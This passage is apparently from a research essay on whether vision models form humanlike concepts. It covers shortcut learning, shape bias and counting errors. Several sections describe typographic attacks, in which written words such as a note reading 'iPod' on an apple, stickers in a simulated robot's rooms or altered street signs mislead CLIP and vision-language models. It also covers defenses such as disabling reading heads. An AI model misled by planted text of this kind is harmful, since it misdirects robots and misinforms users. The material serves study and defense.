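The last network was trained on Waterbirds without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, and it did very badly on such images. When nothing misleading was behind the bird, it did about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its failure on mismatched backgrounds was therefore a failure of performance in the sense Firestone borrows from linguistics, meaning that the network had learned to tell the birds apart but its answers did not reflect this.

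Much of this competence, however, came from earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, gave it a new last layer, and got 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive. The Waterbirds results thus show that a shortcut need not erase what a network already represents, but not that a network will learn about birds while a shortcut is available.

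Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks misclassified every mismatched picture in the worst-performing group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. If even 1% of the training pictures broke the correlation, a new last layer recovered high accuracy on cars and trucks too. So a network can learn the harder feature alongside the shortcut, unless the shortcut both predicts the training labels perfectly and is far simpler.

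Networks don't always separate the shortcut cleanly from the features of the object itself. Le and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that detects skin cancer. No cancerous training picture had a coloured patch on the skin, while nearly half of the harmless ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on harmless spots without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some features that the new layer kept responded to the patch when there was one and to the spot when there wasn't, though the maps used to show this are imperfect. Changing the last layer can't separate two cues that share a feature in this way.

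Retraining the last layer also reduces texture bias only partly. Doing so on stylized pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained on such pictures throughout.

### Which part of the network fixes the concept

These results make it hard to apply the fourth premise of the argument for alien concepts, that what a system tracks fixes its concept, because different layers of a network can track different things. The output of a Waterbirds network tracks a blend of bird and background. The layer below tracks both, and a new last layer can be trained to classify either one. Izmailov and colleagues classified the type of bird with 91.1% accuracy in the worst group and the type of background with 91.4%.

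If a network's concept is located in its output, the network had a strange concept of *waterbird*, part bird and part scenery, and acquired a nearly normal one when researchers replaced a few thousand of its roughly 26 million weights. If the concept is instead located in the internal features, the network had the normal one all along and misapplied the word. The second description seems better for the networks that did well on grey backgrounds, but the experiments don't require it. They do show that even systematic errors are poor evidence that a network lacks the concept.

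The weaker premise, that the features a system relies on limit which new cases it will sort as people do, still stands, because the network goes on mislabelling gulls in forests until somebody retrains it. The repair also depended on people who already knew what the shortcut was and could supply pictures in which it failed. When bird and background match perfectly in training, the labels fit "waterbird" and "bird over water" equally well, much as past emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". The labels on the balanced pictures fit only "waterbird", so retraining on them could teach the network the distinction people meant.

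### Learning what each class looks like

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x, and can use any cue that separates the classes. A *generative classifier* learns p(x | y), how pictures with a given label tend to look, and picks the label with the highest p(x | y)·p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models. They add noise to a picture, have the model remove it once given the label "landbird" and once given the label "waterbird", and choose the label with the smaller error.

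They reasoned that a classifier that has found a shortcut soon gets most training examples right with confidence, which leaves little error to learn from. A model of the whole picture can't stop there, because it still has to account for the bird. They compared the two kinds of classifier on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Change in the harder test | Ordinary test: standard / generative | Harder test: standard / generative |
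|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst bird and background pairing | 88.8% / 96.8% | 32.2% / 79.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Worst pairing of hair colour and gender | 92.4% / 91.2% | 50.5% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon, tissue slides | A new hospital | 95.2% / 98.3% | 78.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW, satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 51.1% / 62.8% | 27.5% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst group of comments | 90.6% / 79.8% | 53.3% / 61.4% |

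The generative classifiers did better in every harder test, although on CelebA a standard classifier trained on balanced classes scored 68.9%, within half a point of the generative one. All the models were trained from scratch, which explains the very low standard score on Waterbirds. For the same reason, the 79.4% can't be compared directly with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with ImageNet training and balanced pictures.

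The image generators were much larger than the standard classifiers, but enlarging the standard ones did not help. On the comments, Li and colleagues matched the architecture and size exactly. A model that learned to label comments scored 35.7% in the worst group, one that also learned to generate them scored 35.4%, and one that learned to generate them from the label scored 61.4%. The training objective therefore clearly matters, but generative training does not always prevent reliance on shortcuts. It tends to rely on whichever feature is most consistent, which may not be the one people intended. In a simplified mathematical setting, the generative method ignored the shortcut when the intended feature varied little within each class, but did worse than the standard method when that feature was noisy.

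A generative classifier also comes closer to *drawing the same inferences* as a person, since it can infer the rest of the picture from the label. But for a waterbird, what it infers includes the water.

### Vision-language models

CLIP can classify Waterbirds images without training on the dataset, by checking whether each image lies closer to a caption about a landbird or one about a waterbird. Any reliance on the background must therefore come from its web training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that one CLIP model averaged 75.3% accuracy, with 47.2% in the worst group. CLIP does seem to represent the bird, since a correction to its internal representations, described in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), raised worst-group accuracy by 32.3 points on average across several versions. Results also vary a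 good deal with the model and the captions. In *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), CLIP and its relative SigLIP scored about 81% to 95% on variants of the dataset, but their confidence in an answer still depended on the background.

Waterbirds is less suited to testing models that answer questions in text. *SpurLens* (2025) points out that these models never trained on its skewed training set, and that they may make mistakes on its pasted-together images simply because the images look odd.

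Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore looked for shortcuts in ordinary photographs. They collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading cue seemed to be responsible, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, and kept the case if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the cue. This left 124 correlations, on which they tested 15 models:

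| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original photographs. But the researchers chose photographs that had already misled GPT-4o, and models with similar training will tend to make the same mistakes. The scores show that such cases exist and that other models also fail on them, but not how common they are. The generated pictures are somewhat better evidence. On these, o3, which the researchers did not use in the selection, still scored 35 points lower than on ordinary questions.

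Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, so it could often identify what it had overlooked. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain by further training a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the correlations. Its score on correlations left out of the training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The researchers infer that it had learned to attend to the whole scene. But the obvious answer was wrong in every training example, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would also fit the 14% drop in its overall performance.

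*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports similar trouble when objects depart from the usual combinations. Most models correctly answered only about 30% of its colour questions. The models named in these two tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3, date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

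## Written words that override objects: multimodal neurons and typographic attacks

CLIP kept as much of its accuracy on shuffled photographs as people did, but when shown an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", it may label the apple "iPod". This mistake looks absurd to anyone who can read, and image classifiers that never learned to recognize text do not make it.

### How CLIP learns from captions

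OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with a text. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) outline the method in *Not What You Asked For*, a study of household robots. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture I into a list of numbers f(I). Another, the text encoder, turns a caption T into a list g(T) of the same length. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

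s(I, T) = f(I)·g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖).

Training adjusts both encoders so that each picture in a batch becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions. A batch of 100 pairs has 100 similarities to raise and 9,900 to lower.

CLIP can then classify pictures, as with the waterbirds, by comparing them with a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cat". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, presents this flexibility as an important advantage of learning from text.

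Nothing in this procedure trains CLIP to ignore writing. If a photograph shows a sign saying "Joe's Bakery" and the caption contains the same words, reading the sign is an effective way to match them. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes CLIP's ability to spot text to captions that repeat words visible in the picture.

### Neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and names

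Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder by finding the pictures that activated each neuron most and optimizing new pictures to activate it. One of the first neurons they noticed, number 244 in the second-to-last layer of a mid-sized CLIP model, responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings, spider icons, and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron that detects people in the older classifier InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

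The closest comparison is with cells in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists recording from electrodes in patients' brains reported a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI said when it announced the work on CLIP that the cell did not respond to other names.

Goh and colleagues could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons, but they warn against calling these "concept neurons". They compare the neurons to topics, because each one also responds, more weakly, to things associated with its main subject. The Donald Trump neuron responds to Mike Pence, and a neuron for yellow responds to the words "banana" and "lemon". The Spider-Man neuron responds to two distinct things, spiders and the superhero. Other neurons combine subjects that seem to have little in common except spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and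 the name Philip.

### Attacks with pen and paper

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was using text in images to classify them and suggested exploiting this. A *typographic attack* places written words in an image to mislead a model about it. Unlike attacks on pixel values, it requires no computation or access to the model, and anyone can see the change.

To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues added text in eight fixed positions to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the target became the top label. The success rate was 95.4% for "trash" (target "waste container"), 62.2% for "shark" ("great white shark"), 46.5% for "meow" ("Siamese cat"), and 36.4% for "$$$" ("piggy bank"). The writing changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for text that worked well, so these rates are not typical of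 arbitrary words. "Trash" and "meow" do not appear in the labels they triggered, so the attack can work through meaning as well as spelling.

### Abstraction or conflation

The Spider-Man neuron could mean that CLIP has formed a humanlike abstraction that applies to a subject in any form. It could instead mean that CLIP confuses a word with the thing it names, which competent speakers do not do. They know that you can eat an apple but not the word "apple".

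We can't tell from the neuron alone which of these readings is right. The Halle Berry cell also responds to her name, and the person with that cell could presumably still tell the actress from her name. The answer depends on whether the rest of the system distinguishes a thing from its name.

A label can cause an error without anyone confusing the word with the object it names. Suppose a jar labelled "sugar" contains salt. A person who trusts the label is wrong about the contents, but they have used the word as evidence of sugar, not mistaken it for sugar. The apple labelled "iPod" is a better test of conflation, because the fruit is in plain view and the note gives no reason to doubt what it is. But if CLIP can choose only between "apple" and "iPod", it can't report an apple with a note on it. In informal experiments soon after the discovery, better-worded captions greatly reduced these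 errors.

Words also interfere with what people see. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that in the original experiment, naming the ink of 100 such words took 110.3 seconds, compared with 63.3 seconds for 100 plain squares. The ink colours did not slow people down when they read the words. The words hardly affect children who have not learned to read, and the effect grows as reading becomes effortless. People mostly still give the right answer, only more slowly, so they are not confusing the word "red" with the colour red. CLIP cannot take longer over a harder picture, and it made many errors when Goh and colleagues gave it the same task.

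Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, ran a larger version. They printed ten colour words in ten ink colours, which gave 90 conflicting images. CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time but the right caption for the ink only about 20% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP-2, a similar model, scored 100% for the word and 5% to 6% for the ink. When they replaced the words with scrambled letters, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the ink colour, but a conflicting word outweighs it.

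The captions may exaggerate the effect. When the word "red" is printed in blue ink, one of the wrong captions says that the text is written in red, so CLIP can match the printed word to the same word in the caption without treating it as a colour. An earlier experiment suggests that such matching has a large effect. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) placed 150 words on 274 pictures. CLIP changed its answer 74% to 93% of the time when the possible labels included the added word, but 28% to 41% of the time when the labels were at a different level of generality and so did not include it.

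Lemesle and colleagues also found that similarity of meaning between the added word and the picture had no clear effect on CLIP's errors. In people, a word interferes more when its meaning is close to the picture's, so "cat" slows the naming of a dog more than an unrelated word does. The encoder's representations of added words also did not resemble its representations of the corresponding pictures. Both findings are evidence against CLIP having a single abstract concept that covers both word and object, even if individual neurons respond to both. The second is also evidence against the view that CLIP conflates words with objects, since it represents them differently.

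Teker and colleagues also tested six vision-language models that answer in text. When asked "What color is the word in this image?", most tended to name the written word, although the question is ambiguous. On images where the word and ink colour conflicted, Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink correctly 60.0% of the time when asked briefly for the ink colour, but only 31.1% when told to ignore the word. Across nine other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Since the model can score 97%, it has the information it needs, and its low scores are failures to use that information.

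All six are fairly small, open models, and stronger ones may do better. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 leading models named the colour of text almost perfectly but were poor at recognizing font styles. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) argues that such progress hides a weakness that reappears when the question is written inside the image.

### A separable reading circuit

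If CLIP really conflated words with objects, removing its response to writing should damage its ability to recognize things. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested this in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. They suspected that the confusion came from training photographs, in which products and signs often carry the names of the things they accompany. CLIP did link words and objects to some extent. Its image encoder alone matched photographs of places to images of the right written word, such as "playground", 15.6% of the time, far above chance.

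But CLIP's ability to read did not depend on meaning. It could often pick out the right string from 20,000 even when the strings were random letters. Materzyńska and colleagues then trained linear projections, which keep some directions in CLIP's 512-number representation and discard the rest. A projection onto 64 dimensions identified written words better than the full representation did, but almost never recognized objects. Another projection nearly eliminated the ability to read and raised accuracy on photographs with added words from 33.0% to 40.6%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%, so it was far from fully separating reading from object recognition.

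Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, separated the two more precisely by tracing where in the network CLIP models process written words. The models they studied divide a picture into patches and build a summary of it layer by layer, called the class token. Units called attention heads control how much each patch contributes to the summary. Linear probes showed that information about the object accumulated gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers.

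Hufe and colleagues scored each attention head by the share of its attention to the picture that fell on patches containing text. Starting from the highest score, they switched off the heads whose removal improved accuracy on attacked pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads. On pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes fell by less than 1 point. They could also weaken or strengthen an attack by changing how much these heads attended to the patches, which is good evidence that the heads cause the errors.

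This method needs labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identify the heads without labels. They break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and collect the pictures that activate each feature. Pictures that activate an object feature look alike, for example because they all show Siamese cats, while those that activate a reading feature may share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". They also score how far each feature depends on the patches with text. Turning the reading heads' attention away from those patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%.

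These experiments rule out the strongest form of the conflation reading, in which CLIP has one internal state for both a word and its object. CLIP processes information about the two partly separately and combines it late. A weaker form still holds, because in the final comparison with captions CLIP treats the written word as evidence for the object, even when the object is in plain view. This error resembles that of the networks that labelled gulls in forests as landbirds, since in both cases the right information is present but gets too little weight.

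Theories of human picture-word interference usually include a selection stage, which picks the response that suits the task. CLIP's image encoder has nothing comparable, since it produces the same representation of an image whatever the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that also takes an instruction. Standard models scored 48.3% on ImageNet pictures with misleading text, and the new encoder did significantly better when instructed to ignore text and name the object.

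Switching off the reading heads largely stops a CLIP model from detecting the note, but it would equally stop the model from detecting an accurate shop sign. This is cruder than what a person does, which is to read the note, understand that it is only a note and still say "apple".

### How common the weakness still is

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. The 1,162 pictures cover 660 kinds of object. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so a score below 50% means that it usually followed the word. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, with no language model attached, accuracy fell by 26 points on average. Vision-language models varied widely:

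| Model | Language model attached | Writing covered | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L/14-336) | No | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | No | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | Yes | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | Yes | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row. The larger one scores 84.9%, while the encoder alone scores 33.9%, so the encoder must represent most of the objects it appears to miss. Larger language models generally improved scores, but larger CLIP models did not. Training data also affected scores, which ranged from 68% to 92% across versions of one CLIP design trained on different collections.

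Systems that use CLIP directly remain vulnerable to typographic attacks. Iranmanesh and Liu modified a simulated household robot so that CLIP could overrule its object detector, then put stickers bearing the target object's name in the simulated rooms. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, and in some trials the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

Small models with a language model attached were still vulnerable in 2026. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 600 attacked pictures. Average accuracy was 57%, compared with 89% without the added text. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring it or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 65%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%, so the models were evidently responding to what the words meant.

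In the broadest recent test, *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited the writing on street and shop signs in 5,111 scenes and asked 20 models from seven companies where each picture was taken. The median error rose from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with signs that pointed to somewhere else. With those misleading signs, between 6.5% and 20.1% of each model's answers fell within 50 km of the false location.

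That comparison overstates the effect of the false signs, because the edits also removed true ones. On a 100-point score that falls with distance from the true location, the models averaged 47.1 with the original signs and 29.9 with the false ones. Erasing the writing lowered the average by 9.4 points, more than half of the difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, erasing it lowered the score from 64.0 to 50.2, and false signs lowered it slightly further, to 44.4. The models had to give coordinates without reasoning first, which may have made conflicts between the signs and the rest of the picture harder to detect. A sign is normally good evidence of where a picture was taken, so these errors are closer to relying on the wrong label on a jar than to mistaking an apple for an iPod.

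## Whether larger and multimodal models see more like people

Attaching a larger language model to the same CLIP encoder made misleading notes much less effective. We would expect this kind of improvement if the image classifiers of the 2010s were in the valley of confused abstractions. Some other gaps between networks and people have closed in the same way, but others have barely narrowed.

### Shape bias in large models and image generators

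On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, standard networks usually have a shape bias of 20% to 40%, compared with about 96% for people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found a much higher shape bias in the text-to-image models Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti.

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Jaini and colleagues used them much as Li and colleagues used theirs on Waterbirds, except that nobody had trained them to classify. The label was simply part of a text prompt, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer was again the label y that let the model remove added noise from a picture x with the smallest error, measured as the average of

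wₜ · ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y, t)‖²,

where xₜ is the picture with noise level t, x̃ is the model's reconstruction, and wₜ gives more weight to light noise. Parti builds a picture piece by piece, so it can calculate directly how probable the picture is given each label.

The table shows their 2023 results. The last two columns cover 17 sets of difficult pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

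| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on difficult pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and test | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| CLIP, 80 caption wordings | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one caption wording | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
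| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on 4 billion pictures. Individual people scored between 92% and 99% for shape bias, so the scores of all three generators fall within the human range.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise was largely responsible. Noise hides fine detail, including most texture, before it hides an object's outline, so a model that learns to remove noise has to rely on the outline. To test this, they added the same kind of noise to the training pictures of an ordinary ResNet-50, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. It reached 78% only when the test pictures were noisy as well. The extra 21 points may mean only that the noise hid their texture. Low resolution may have raised Imagen's shape bias in a similar way, since it was given the pictures at 64 × 64 pixels. Neither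 explanation applies to Parti, which does not use diffusion and was given larger pictures.

The two CLIP rows come from the same network. Changing the captions moved its shape bias by 23 points, which is more than the difference between ViT-22B and people.

### Steering a model by prompt

Vision-language models can be asked to attend to shape or to texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the cue-conflict pictures to models from 2023 and early 2024 as multiple-choice questions and found shape biases of 53% to 74%, far above that of a ResNet-50. Most of the gain seems to come from the image encoder. Of eleven models compared with their own encoders, two had a significantly higher shape bias than the encoder and two had a significantly lower one.

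With prompts found by automatic search, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%. Prompts shifted models towards texture more easily than towards shape. People also follow such instructions only partly, since those told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models and people on seven other conflicts. The conflict most like shape against texture combines the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. Part of this gap may come from viewing conditions, because fine detail is hard to see on a small or distant screen.

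Prompts worked better for some cues than for others. The four main models almost always complied when told to describe the left half of a picture, or the object instead of the word printed over it, but when told to name the coarse picture, they did so at most 67.5% of the time. The cues that resisted prompting were also hard to read from the models' internal activity with linear probes, which is a likely reason the prompts often failed. When the researchers trained a few extra inputs for the image encoder without changing any weights, two models named the coarse picture about 99% of the time.

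Worked examples in the prompt hardly helped. After seeing five pictures labelled by the word printed on them, models could usually state the rule but followed it in only 3% to 35% of cases, an unusually clear gap between competence and performance.

People also trust a cue more when it is more reliable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that six vision-language models do the same when image and text conflict, but that they adjust only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would.

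### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can both recognize 80% of a set of pictures and fail on entirely different ones. *Error consistency* measures whether their failures coincide more often than chance would produce. If o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

For observers with accuracies p and q, the agreement expected by chance is e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, including 4 pictures that both get wrong. If they share 8 of their 20 failures instead, they are both right on 68 pictures and both wrong on 8, so they agree on 76%, and κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 failures and 0 if they shared only the expected 4.

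In 2023, Imagen had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.31, well below people's consistency with each other. In the example, 0.31 would mean that the model and a person share about 9 of 20 failures, and ResNet-50's 0.21 would mean they share about 7. ViT-22B recognized difficult pictures more accurately than people did and had four times ResNet-50's shape bias, but its error consistency was only 0.05 higher. The ResNet-50 tested with noise had a high shape bias and the lowest consistency in the table. A model can therefore have a strong shape bias, and even be more accurate than people, but still fail on mostly different pictures.

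The measure is also lenient because it records only whether each answer was right. If a person mistakes a dog's silhouette for a bear and a model mistakes it for a car, they count as agreeing.

Models may do well on distorted pictures partly because their training data included similar ones. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the distortions in an older test, ImageNet-C, resemble the pictures in large web collections more than the distortions in a new test designed to be unfamiliar do. Modern models' scores had levelled off on the old test but still varied widely on the new one.

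Free descriptions of scenes show more convergence between models and people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared descriptions by people with those by models from across a decade. On complex scenes, the older models' descriptions were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones. For instance, they missed objects that people mentioned. Multimodal language models described the scenes much as people did. However, the similarity scores came from measures based on Gemini and GPT, which may favour descriptions written in the style of such models.

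### Shapes hidden in a scene

A village can be drawn so that its roofs and trees together form the outline of an animal. People easily recognize hidden shapes like this, although no small part of the picture suggests them. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on a benchmark of 6,874 such pictures, with 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene. A ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them and a large vision transformer in 17.1%. Even when the prompt told them to look for a shape, GPT-4o found it in 15.2% of pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The best score, 36.2%, came from a much smaller ResNet-50 whose training imitated the development of infant vision.

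A difference between the tests may explain why these scores seem to conflict with the visual anagram results, where the best models came close to people. Every piece of an anagram belongs to an animal, and only the arrangement decides which one. In a hidden-shape picture, each piece is good evidence for a different answer, the village. A model might be able to use arrangement and still follow the local evidence when the two conflict. Models that prefer shape in the cue-conflict test can also miss hidden shapes. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures found only 14.3% of them, and its internal activity grouped the pictures by scene.

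### Answers from memory

Multimodal models also make a kind of mistake that a plain classifier cannot. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 2.5% for five-legged mammals. About three quarters of their answers gave the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background evidently made the models more likely to give the usual number.

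By late 2026 some models did much better on this benchmark, though still poorly for a task this simple. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, used 128 of its questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier average. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built a new set of 554 pairs of pictures and tested people as well:

| Test and date | Model or observer | Accuracy |
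|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, 2025 | Average of five models | 17.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026, altered pictures | Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.5% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1% |
| | Average of 16 models | 49.5% |
| | People | 97.5% |

The human score is based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, so a typical individual would score somewhat lower, but hardly 48 points lower. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, which tests older models, also reports drops of about 30% for closed models on counterintuitive pictures.

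Poor counting explains little of this, since 77% of the errors in Alzahrani and colleagues' test gave exactly the usual number. Models overlooked a missing part more often than an added one, giving the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when parts had been removed and 22% to 36% when parts had been added. Calling a parrot "animal" in the question made almost no difference, whereas blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, so the sight of the parrot seems to prompt the usual answer more than its name does. Warning the models that counts might be unrealistic also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8.

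Two cases that Zhang and colleagues picked for being hard suggest that the same wrong answer can have different causes. In all ten runs, Qwen3.8-27B answered that a five-legged wolf had four legs. An edit to its weights that gave it a finer view of the picture corrected this in all five runs. With the same edit, the model still answered "four" for an Audi logo with five rings. A second edit, which made it follow a counting procedure, led to the right answer in most runs. The wolf error seems to come from too coarse a view of the picture, while in the Audi case the model could apparently make out the rings but relied on what it had learned about Audi logos.

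Such errors are hard to use as evidence that models have alien concepts. A model that says "four" has inferred the number of legs from "dog", as any person would, so it does well if the test is whether it draws the same inferences as people. It differs from people in keeping to that inference when the picture contradicts it.

### Scale, training and tuning to the test

Scores can rise because models are larger, learn from different data or towards a different objective, or have been trained for the test. Each explanation has different implications for the valley of confused abstractions hypothesis, which predicts that concepts become clearer as models become more capable.

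Narrow gains are a sign of tuning. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models on computer-drawn animals with varying numbers of legs. Their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but gains on other altered objects were smaller and inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues' edits also raised scores on other benchmarks, though by less. The edits added 16.4 points on Vo and colleagues' benchmark, which had supplied some of the questions used to develop them, and an average of 6.1 points on five benchmarks that had not. An improvement confined to the trained test isn't evidence about the valley either way, because a model can learn to count drawn legs without changing its concept of a dog.

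The evidence is strongest for the effects of training data and objective. The three image generators had a higher shape bias than ViT-22B, although they were smaller and had learned from less data. On the altered pictures, Zhang and colleagues measured 41.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, which is the same size. Tuning to the benchmark, which had been public for over a year, could account for some of that jump, but size could not. If training matters this much, a single curve from weak models to strong ones leaves out the main variable. The results fit better with the view that concepts converge when systems face similar pressures. A defender of the valley can still reply that the image generators are more capable, because drawing a whole animal demands more of a model than labelling one.

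Isolating the effect of scale requires comparing models of different sizes from the same family. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models usually relied less on the expected count, although in the Gemma 3 family they relied on it more. Gavrikov and colleagues tested seven conflicts in 2026, and the models' choices changed consistently with size only when an object conflicted with a printed word. In that test, the smallest Qwen3.5 model named the object 29.4% of the time, people 67.5%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model 96.5%.

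That overshoot is compatible with Olah's graph, in which concepts become alien again beyond human level. But the graph also has a stretch before that point where concepts should be most humanlike, so error consistency should be high there. In 2023, no model came close to the error consistency between people, whether it was less accurate than people on difficult pictures or, like ViT-22B, more accurate.

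## Adversarial images against large vision-language models

If models' concepts become more humanlike as the models improve, faint image patterns optimized to cause errors should mislead the best vision-language models less often than they misled older classifiers. So far, these patterns still mislead the best models, and one altered image can mislead models from many companies.

### One picture, many models

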